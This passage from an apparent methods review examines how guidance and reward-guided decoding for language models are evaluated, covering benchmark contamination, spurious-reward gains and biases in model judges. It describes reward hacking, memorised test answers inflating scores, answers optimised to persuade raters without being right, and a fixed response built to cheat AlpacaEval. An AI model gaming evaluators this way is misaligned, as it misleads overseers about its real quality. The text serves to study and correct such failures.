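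The cause is disputed. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the training algorithm's limit on each change in a token's probability. For a token that is already very likely, the upper limit is above 1 and never takes effect, so training tends to reinforce outputs that were already likely. They argue that in Qwen it reinforces the tendency to write solutions as Python code without running them. Before training, 60.9% of Qwen's answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

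Wu and colleagues accept that likely tokens gain an advantage but argue that on MATH-500 these tokens are memorised answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5- and 10-step ones. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. This fits their explanation, but novelty is not the only difference between long arithmetic expressions and competition problems. Code-style reasoning may also help less with the arithmetic. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts and models.

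Best-of-n with random scores can't produce such gains, because it returns an ordinary sample from the base model. Logit arithmetic might, since it can change how the base model presents its answers. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the MATH-500 accuracy of the Qwen base models, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its accuracy without the template. A guide that changes only the format could likewise help the base model produce memorised answers, which would look like better reasoning.

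Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and including a meaningless reward as a control. For logit arithmetic, a comparable control would be a guide tuned on correctly formatted answers with random results. If this guide helps as much as the real one, the gain doesn't come from the real guide's knowledge of mathematics.

### Guides tuned on the test questions

A guide tuned on the test can pass the answers to the base model. Suppose that tuning raises the small model's probability for the correct answer token from 0.1 to 0.9, while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The odds of the correct token rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Logit arithmetic with $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the base model's odds by the same factor, so a token with probability 0.2 ends up at 0.95. A larger $\alpha$ raises it further. Accuracy on the leaked questions can therefore keep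 rising with guidance strength after accuracy on new questions has begun to fall.

Even a small amount of leaked test data can raise a tuned model's score substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, 13,735 examples in total. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on the six benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. The effect varies widely between models. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive training on test items raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.3 points in one model and 54.7 in another.

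The leaks in these experiments were deliberate, but test questions also get into training data by accident. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists overlaps found by searching for shared eight-token sequences. Prompts from TruthfulQA appear in the UltraFeedback preference data, and prompts from MATH appear in the NuminaMath collection.

Tuning the large model directly on the guide's data is otherwise a useful comparison, but it doesn't reveal benchmark answers that leaked into that data. The large model learns those answers too, so the share of the gap recovered may look normal even though both scores are inflated.

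### Reward models trained on the benchmark's prompts

A reward model will probably separate good answers from bad ones better on a prompt it has seen with examples of both than on a new prompt. Suppose the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation 0.4 larger than those of right answers. If right answers score 1 point higher on average, Yano and colleagues' formula puts the turning point at around 23 samples. If familiarity with the prompts widens this gap to 1.5 points, the turning point moves to around 1,100. A sweep to $n = 512$ on familiar prompts would then miss a decline that begins at around 23 samples on new ones.

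*ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 questions from the 1983 to 2023 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Four reward models that score individual reasoning steps each selected one answer per question. *ThinkBench* then repeated the test with rewritten questions that had the same answers. Some versions moved the problem to a new setting, and others added typos or irrelevant text.

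| Selection method | Original | Rewritten | Lead over majority vote, original | Lead over majority vote, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.4% | 46.4% | – | – |
| Math-Shepherd | 52.8% | 45.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| OpenR | 52.6% | 47.2% | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork | 58.2% | 50.0% | +5.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen | 53.8% | 47.6% | +1.4 | +1.2 |

*ThinkBench* treats the lower accuracy with all four reward models as a sign of leaked questions. But majority voting, which uses no reward model, also lost 6 points, so most of the decline comes from the base model's answers or from the rewriting. The scoring method also lowers the rewritten score, because half of it is the worst result among three altered versions. The leads over majority voting are more informative about the reward models. Three of the four shrank, as expected under contamination, but apart from Skywork's, the changes are at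 most five questions in 500. The table also covers only one value of $n$, so it can't show whether the turning point moves.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a looser definition of contamination that also includes training on other questions from the same distribution, such as a benchmark's own training split. By this standard, Yu and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar answers had an advantage on GSM8K, because its network learned from answers to GSM8K training questions.

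### Checking for contamination

Partial-prompt completion is an easy first check, but the hidden part must be long enough that a model can't guess it. When Wu and colleagues showed Llama3.1-8B the first 80% of each question, it reproduced the rest word for word for 10% of AIME 2025 questions and 5% of LiveMathBench questions, although both benchmarks are newer than the model. Evaluators therefore need to compare completion rates on old questions with rates on new ones. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends combining the test with searches for matching text and with new test sets. A reward model outputs a number and can't complete a question, so checking it requires searching its training data.

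Questions written after the training cutoff avoid contamination if they are newer than every model in the experiment, including the guide and the reward model. They must also be shown to be about as hard as the old ones, because otherwise a drop in scores may only mean that they are harder. For GSM1k, a new set written to match GSM8K, annotators tried to pick the new problem out of a set of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets.

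Changing the numbers in an old question keeps most of its difficulty and makes the memorised answer wrong. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, changing either the numbers or only the wording reduced contaminated models' accuracy to nearly zero, the level of uncontaminated models. But rewording alone is a weaker check. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit of ARC, a multiple-choice science test, that missed 49 points of deliberate contamination. The model answered all 100 leaked questions correctly and 98 of the 100 reworded ones, probably because the answer options had not changed.

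The most informative check in a guidance study is to run the full range of guidance strengths on both old and new questions, with the same models, prompts and sampling settings. A smaller drop in score on the old questions suggests that the base model is contaminated, a larger gain suggests that the guide is, and a peak at a higher guidance strength suggests that the reward model is. Differences in difficulty can produce similar patterns, so altered versions of the old questions are a better comparison than an unrelated new test.

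Such a comparison needs a lot of data. In the worked example, the fall is 6 points on old questions and 10 on new ones. With one answer per question at each strength, it would take about 2,300 questions in each set to make the 4-point difference between these falls twice its standard error. Drawing many answers to each question reduces the number of questions needed. When Hou and colleagues tested the same clean model twice, its results on individual questions differed by an average of 19 points with one answer per question and 4 points with 50.

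## Language-model judges and what their win rates mean

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. A model judge costs far less than human raters, and it doesn't have to be trained on the guide's preference data. Its verdicts still contain errors, and the win rates that summarize them are easy to misread.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

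In single-answer scoring, the judge reads a prompt and one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie.

Single-answer scoring suits a sweep over guidance strengths because ten strengths need only ten scores per prompt, whereas comparing every pair would take 45 judgments. But a judge that gives nearly every competent answer a 7 or an 8 may miss a small decline. Pairwise comparison can pick up smaller differences, but a win rate depends on the opponent. Winning 60% of comparisons against an unguided 7-billion-parameter model is much easier than winning 60% against GPT-4 Turbo.

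Some studies combine scoring with comparison. Khanov and colleagues showed GPT-4 both answers at once, asked it to score each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insight, and counted the answer with the higher score as the winner. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) has four judges score 70 research proposals on six qualities, then rank the proposals that address the same question.

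The position of an answer can sway a judge, so researchers usually randomise the order. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of prompts and judges the rest correctly. If the guided answer always comes first, it wins 60% of the time even when the two methods are equally good. Random order brings this back to 50%, but the judge is still less sensitive to real differences, so a method that deserves a 60% win rate gets only 58%.

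### Sampling error and ties

A win rate comes from a sample of prompts. If the true rate is $w$, there are $n$ prompts and no comparisons tie, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

With 300 prompts, a common number in guidance papers, the 95% margin of error is 5.7 points at a win rate of 50% and 5.4 points at 64%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

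The margin for a difference between two win rates is larger, about 8 points with 300 separate prompts at each strength. If the true win rate drops by 3 points after the turning point, reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 2,100 prompts at each strength. Using the same prompts at both strengths usually reduces the margin, but a sweep with 300 prompts will reliably detect only large declines.

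An ordinary win rate near 37% on AlpacaEval 2.0 still has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, even with 805 prompts. Zhou and colleagues' chunk-level search beat best-of-n by 1.3 points with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and the Zephyr guide, which is too little to show which method is better for that model. Its lead in all ten pairings of guide and base model is better evidence that it outperforms best-of-n.

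Ties inflate the win-or-tie rates that many papers report. If two methods are equally good and a share $t$ of comparisons tie, each method wins $(1-t)/2$ of the time, so the win-or-tie rate is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If ties count as full wins and 30% of comparisons are ties, two identical systems would each have a 65% win rate against the other. Counting a tie as half a win keeps both win rates at 50%.

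Khanov and colleagues report that *ARGS* won or tied against greedy decoding 64.33% of the time, but their table of results doesn't separate wins from ties. On 300 prompts, that is 193 wins or ties and 107 losses. If 86 of the 193 were ties, *ARGS* won exactly as often as it lost. The table below gives this break-even point for all four comparisons, and the largest share of ties at which wins would still exceed losses by more than chance would explain (at the 95% level, ignoring ties).

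| *ARGS* compared with | Win or tie | Losses out of 300 | Ties at which wins equal losses | Most ties for a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 64.3% | 107 | 28.7% | 18% |
| Contrastive search | 62.0% | 114 | 24.0% | 13% |
| Nucleus sampling | 55.3% | 134 | 10.7% | No clear lead even without ties |
| Top-k sampling | 54.3% | 137 | 8.7% | No clear lead even without ties |

Whole-number scores make ties likely. Suppose GPT-4 gave every answer a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, whatever the method. Then 37.5% of comparisons would tie, and two identical methods would have win-or-tie rates of 69%, higher than any in the table. The advantage over greedy decoding may well be real, but the published figure isn't enough to establish it. A separate comparison with a model tuned by reinforcement learning gave a win-or-tie rate of 72.33%, which two equally good methods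 would reach only if 44.7% of comparisons tied.

By the same arithmetic, two equally good methods would each have a win-or-tie rate of 66% if 32% of their comparisons were ties. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 66% and took it as a sign that reward hacking did not explain their gains. Low win-or-tie rates are easier to interpret. When the rate fell below 40% in their rerun of *ARGS*, the guided answers lost outright more than 60% of the time.

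### How far judges agree with people

The usual defence of GPT-4 as a judge comes from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for testing chat models. Khanov and colleagues cite it as finding that GPT-4 agrees with human evaluations over 80% of the time.

A second early check shows what such a figure can leave out. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers and GPT-4 to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Each comparison was against the best version of a model tuned by reinforcement learning. One GPT-4 prompt asked which summary covered the important points better, and a second also asked which was more concise. The table uses the second prompt. The last column is Cohen's kappa, calculated here from the published percentages. It measures agreement beyond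 chance as a share of the maximum possible, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Summaries from | Human win rate | GPT-4 win rate | GPT-4 agrees with people | People agree with each other | Kappa, GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 54% | 67% | 65% | 0.33 |
| Model before preference tuning | 43% | 32% | 79% | – | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, high temperature | 17% | 12% | 85% | 87% | 0.40 |

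GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the researchers concluded that it was a reasonable proxy for human judgement. But the 85% agreement in the last row is only slightly better than the 83% that a rule of always choosing the opponent would have achieved, because the high-temperature summaries were so poor. Agreement was lower in the two closer contests, at 67% for DPO and 79% for the model before preference tuning. Neighbouring points on a guidance curve are also close in quality, so a judge's verdicts on them are probably less dependable too.

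A high agreement rate also doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate. GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed on 21% of comparisons for the model before preference tuning. Their win rates for it differed by 11 points, so in about 16% of comparisons the volunteers chose this model and GPT-4 did not, and in about 5% the reverse was true. For DPO they disagreed more often, on 33% of comparisons, but the disagreements nearly cancelled out, so the win rates differed by only 4 points. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can be wrong about a win rate by up to 20 points if all its errors favour one method.

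The win rate also depended on the prompt given to GPT-4. With the simpler prompt, DPO's win rate was 47%, so it appeared to lose a comparison that it won with the other prompt and with human readers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's tendency to favor longer, more repetitive summaries.

As with a marking script, errors that don't favour either method flatten the curve without moving its peak. A judge that reverses the correct verdict on a share $e$ of prompts multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by $1-2e$. At $e = 0.2$, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56%, and detecting the difference from 50% takes about 2.8 times as many prompts.

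Agreement was similar in more recent checks on everyday requests. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of safety training in different languages, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs of answers without seeing the model judge's choices. Kappa between the annotator and the model judge was 0.66 for English, 0.63 for Korean and 0.65 for Chinese. With so few pairs, each value is uncertain by more than 0.1, so the differences between languages could be due to chance. Each language had only one annotator, so we don't know how well two native speakers would have agreed.

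Most of the disagreement in that study was over whether to call a tie. When neither the judge nor the annotator called one, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. The researchers overstate this result when they say that disagreement is confined to ties, because the judge and annotator still picked opposite winners in 7% to 12% of the remaining pairs. The disagreement over ties is another reason to distrust win-or-tie rates, which depend directly on how readily a judge calls a tie.

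### Expert work that judges cannot rank

Agreement on summaries and everyday requests may not carry over to work that needs expertise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

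Baig and colleagues kept only clear cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. The scores of researchers outside that discussion agreed with the labels 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The models scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but only 48% when it used little reasoning. Each score has a margin of about 10 points, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

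Changing the protocol made little difference. Fable 5 scored 60% when it saw both proposals together and 58% when it scored them one at a time. Order mattered more, since reversing the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Baig and colleagues therefore averaged over both orders, which takes twice as many judge calls but keeps the result from depending on a randomly chosen order.

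The models failed partly because, when both proposals addressed the same research question, they often focused on how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall accuracy of 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. This mistake would matter less in most tests of guidance, where the aim is to answer the prompt well.

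The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven because the researchers could discuss their scores and the models could not. Replying to a comment on the *TASTE* announcement, one of its authors agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion.

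A test the size of *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could reduce the margin of error from 10 points to about 3. It contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores.

Harm from guidance is hard to detect with a judge that is only 60% accurate, because an error rate of 0.4 shrinks every effect to a fifth of its size. If strong guidance lowered the true win rate on expert tasks from 60% to 50%, the measured rate would fall only from 52% to 50%. The curve would look flat, and a reader might conclude that guidance did no harm.

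### Win rates in place of gold reward

On tasks where judges are reasonably accurate, a win rate can replace gold reward on the vertical axis of a curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* for models they trained to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each method, they tried seven values of the setting that controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

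With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models with the loosest limits on divergence did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all when trained with IPO. An adjustment that discouraged long summaries changed the curve, but the win rate still fell.

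Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a parabola in the divergence. But their formula for best-of-n, a parabola in the square root of the divergence, fitted about equally well. The win rates therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which formula describes it.

These experiments concern training rather than decoding, and their turning points don't transfer to guidance because divergence grows at different rates under different methods. The training methods also have no separate reward model, so the curves show quality falling as divergence grows, but not a proxy reward rising at the same time. Still, the experiments show that a judge can reveal a decline without training a gold reward model. They also matter for logit arithmetic and chunk-level beam search, where the guides are often DPO models, because a guide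 trained past its own peak could give a flawed signal even when the guidance is weak. Checking the guide's accuracy on preference pairs may not reveal this, because with DPO and SLiC that accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues ran best-of-n on single-turn dialogue with GPT-4 as the judge, and the win rate levelled off at around 128 samples. This plateau could mean that optimizing the proxy does no harm, but the win rate could also start to decline at larger n, or be declining by too little to detect with the number of prompts used.

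Like any other scorer, a judge used as the gold signal can share the guide's errors. DPO training tends to lengthen answers, so if GPT-4 overrated long summaries in the 2024 experiments, the true decline was steeper than measured.

Win rates also ignore how much better or worse each answer is, which average gold reward takes into account. Suppose guidance improves most answers slightly but makes 2% of them dangerous. Those answers can lower the win rate by at most 2 points, however bad they are, and the small improvements can easily outweigh that. Reporting the judge's lowest scores alongside the win rate would expose such cases.

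### Human raters as the standard

Researchers validate judges against people, so the validation is only as reliable as the human verdicts. Those verdicts take a lot of time when the work is difficult. In *TASTE*, each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every five research questions. With four researchers for each of 45 questions, the study took 90 hours of expert time to produce 92 usable pairs. To measure a guidance curve with five strengths and 300 prompts, people would have to read 1,500 guided answers and 300 unguided ones, which would take 300 hours at ten minutes each.

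People also disagree, which limits the score that any judge can reach. Imagine that each rater matches the consensus of a large group with probability $q$, and that raters' errors are independent. Two raters then agree with probability $A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

A judge that always matched the consensus would agree with a single rater only a share $q$ of the time. In *TASTE*, researchers' initial, unfiltered preferences agreed with each other just 53% of the time, so such a judge would have scored about 62% against them. After filtering, they agreed 77% of the time, which raises this ceiling to 87%. Label noise therefore explains little of why Fable 5 scored only 60% on the final benchmark. It matters more for the DPO summaries, where people agreed with each other 65% of the time. The ceiling there is 77%, and GPT-4's 67% is closer to that than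 to 50%.

Discussion and filtering make labels more reliable, but they also leave only pairs with a clear winner in the benchmark. A judge could do well on these pairs and still miss the small differences between outputs at neighbouring guidance strengths.

Averaging over many raters reduces random disagreement but can't correct a mistake that most of them make. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that answers optimized for human approval can persuade people without being right. They studied training, but best-of-n with a reward model trained on human choices also selects for answers that people would approve of.

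Suppose stronger guidance reduces the share of correct answers from 70% to 60% but makes wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 60% of them instead of 30%. If raters accept every correct answer, overall approval rises from 79% to 84% while accuracy falls by 10 points. A judge that reproduced these ratings perfectly would show the same false improvement, and its agreement with people would be taken as evidence that it was reliable.

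Questions with known answers can expose this problem if neither the raters nor the judge sees the answer key. Researchers can then measure the share of wrong answers they accept at each guidance strength. If that share rises with strength, the raters and the judge are probably also too generous toward responses to open-ended requests at high strengths.

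## Judge bias and how to correct for it

Random mistakes by a judge only flatten the curve of win rate against guidance strength. A bias towards a particular kind of answer, such as a long one, can also move the curve's peak or hide the decline after it if stronger guidance produces more answers of that kind.

### Position

Some judges favour the answer in a particular position, whatever the answers contain. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges for this in *Reliability without Validity* by showing them pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the first answer 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2.

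These figures understate how many verdicts depend on the order. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position wins once and the average stays at 50%. Only pairs on which the judge picks the same position twice can shift the average. Without ties, a bias of 19.2 points therefore means that order decided at least 38% of the pairs. The problem was often worse among older judges. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that swapping two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

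Running the judge again with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95, yet both had a position bias above 10 points.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge for a verdict in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdicts disagree. Like randomising the order, this removes the favoured position's advantage but leaves the judge less sensitive to real differences.

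### Length and formatting

A judge may treat length as a sign of effort or completeness. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. This difference is larger than most reported gains from guidance, though some readers do want more detail.

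On their leaderboard, a system called Samba-CoE-v0.2 had a win rate of 21.8%, and its best-of-16 version had 27.0% with answers 7% longer on average. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 5.2 points to 3.9. Another best-of-16 entry, built on a Mistral model, wrote much longer answers, and the adjustment lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether newer judges still favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between ordinary MT-Bench answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was padded with filler, and scored each judge's preference for the longer one, where zero meant no preference.

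| Judge | Correlation with length, ordinary answers | Preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The two measures are on different scales, and ordinary answers differ in more than length. A correlation over all pairs can also be near zero if a judge rewards length on some prompts and penalises it on others. The expanded pairs are the more relevant test for a study of guidance, because a guide with a length bias tends to add words without adding content. Llama 3.3 would overrate such a guide, and Claude Sonnet 4 might slightly underrate it.

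Headings, lists and equations can sway a judge in the same way. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a direct test that pairs wrong answers in professional formatting with right answers in plain text. Formatting matters here because optimization can change it greatly. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning made lists far more common.

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists such cues. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that several judges with high accuracy on unaltered answers were easily swayed when the answers included biasing features. Length, position and attractive presentation were the most persistent problems. General-purpose models resisted them better than models trained for judging.

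### Preference for the judge's own text

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles and compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. For any two models, the percentages of comparisons in which each preferred its own summary added up to more than 100%. If both had judged by quality alone, the total would have been 100%, because they would have picked the same summary each time.

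Models may favour their own text because they recognise it. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries raised or lowered their preference for them roughly in proportion. When the judges were told who wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the other summary if the labels were swapped, but only on one of the two datasets. Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either, so recognition is a likely cause but not an established one.

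AlpacaEval 2.0 is exposed to this bias because GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. If the bias lowers every win rate, guided or unguided, by a similar amount, the curve keeps its shape. The comparison becomes unfair when guidance changes how closely the text resembles the judge's.

### Kinship between the judge and the guide

A model's text can resemble the judge's because the model learned from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small models against each other.

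Li and colleagues' leakage score compares the win rate a small model gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from that teacher and the rival teacher. If the average is 50%, a score of 20% means that the teacher gave its student a win rate of 60% and the rival gave it 40%. The table shows how the score for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model depended on the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

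| Relation | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The leakage score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was also much lower when the student model learned from the judge's preferences by DPO (5.2%) than when it imitated the judge's text (23.6%). Smaller students tended to show more leakage, perhaps because they pick up repeated habits of style more easily than content.

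The judges mostly could not tell which answers came from their own students, so this bias doesn't depend on the recognition that Panickssery and colleagues studied. A small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

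These findings matter for logit arithmetic because it adds whatever tuning changed in the guide to the base model's logits. If the guide learned to imitate the judge's text, the base model may take on the judge's style along with any real skill. The DPO figure is more relevant to guides such as Zephyr, which was trained on GPT-4's preference labels and which Zhou and colleagues tested with a GPT-4 judge. Li and colleagues studied trained models, not guided ones, so the size of the effect under guidance is unknown.

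Models can also be similar without any such link. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong option, than their accuracies would produce by chance. Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key.

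As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Much of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained with accuracy held constant. A guide that passes the judge's misconceptions to the base model could therefore raise the base model's marks while making it less accurate.

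### How a falling curve can appear to rise

Bias does more harm under optimization because guidance changes which mistakes the judge has the opportunity to make. Imagine a judge that wrongly prefers a worse answer 60% of the time if it is polished and 10% of the time if it is plain. At mild guidance, a fifth of the worse answers are polished, so the judge wrongly favours

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 20\%$$

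of them. At strong guidance, three fifths are polished and the figure is 40%. The judge has not changed, but its error rate has doubled.

Let $w$ be the true win rate of the guided answers, $s$ the share of real improvements that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of worse answers that it wrongly favours. Without ties, the measured win rate follows the same formula as a marking script's measured accuracy:

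$$p = s\,w + f\,(1-w).$$

Suppose the judge recognises 80% of real improvements at both strengths.

| | Mild guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate, $w$ | 60% | 45% |
| Real improvements recognised, $s$ | 80% | 80% |
| Worse answers wrongly favoured, $f$ | 20% | 40% |
| Measured win rate, $p$ | 56% | 58% |

From mild to strong guidance, the true win rate falls by 15 points while the measured rate rises by 2. A researcher who trusted the judge would choose strong guidance, although its answers are worse than the comparison answers more than half the time. The measured rate for strong guidance would drop below the 56% for mild guidance only if the true win rate for strong guidance fell below 40%.

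Deliberate manipulation can inflate a judge's scores much further. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) designed one fixed response, unrelated to the prompts, that had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Ordinary guidance is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but the result shows that a high win rate does not guarantee useful answers, even after adjusting for length.

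### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues' adjustment estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For prompt $x$, the predicted probability that model $m$ beats the baseline is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right),$$

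where $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and $\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)$ is the standard deviation of this difference. The first term, $\theta_m$, represents the model's general quality. The second represents the effect of length, and the tanh function limits the influence of very large differences. In the third, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ allows that difficulty to affect each model differently.

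The corrected win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts, with the length term set to zero. Suppose that $\theta_m$ and $\psi_m$ are both zero, $\phi_m$ is 0.8, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The raw win rate would be $\sigma(0.8 \times 0.76)$, or 65%, and the corrected win rate would be 50%.

With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% under the concise instructions to 51.6% under the detailed ones. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is moderate (p = 0.07).

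The regression can attribute losses to short length when the answers are simply bad. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left the best ones intact, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression without a penalty raised it to 25.9% by attributing the losses to length. They added a mild penalty on $\phi_m$ to discourage this, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%. If over-steering makes some answers break off early, the regression could similarly raise the win rate too much.

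The opposite error is possible when guidance lengthens nearly every answer. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which the model wrote more with prompts on which it wrote less. If hardly any short answers remain, the regression can't separate length from quality, and the penalty on $\phi_m$ pushes it to attribute the effect of length to the model. Researchers could also add other features, such as the number of lists, but only for biases they already suspect.

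### Judges from several families

A second judge from another family can reveal a preference that the two do not share. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge, but 32.7% and 28.2% with the other two judges. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order. The gaps between those models were mostly large, so judges may not agree on how to rank two settings of one guidance method.

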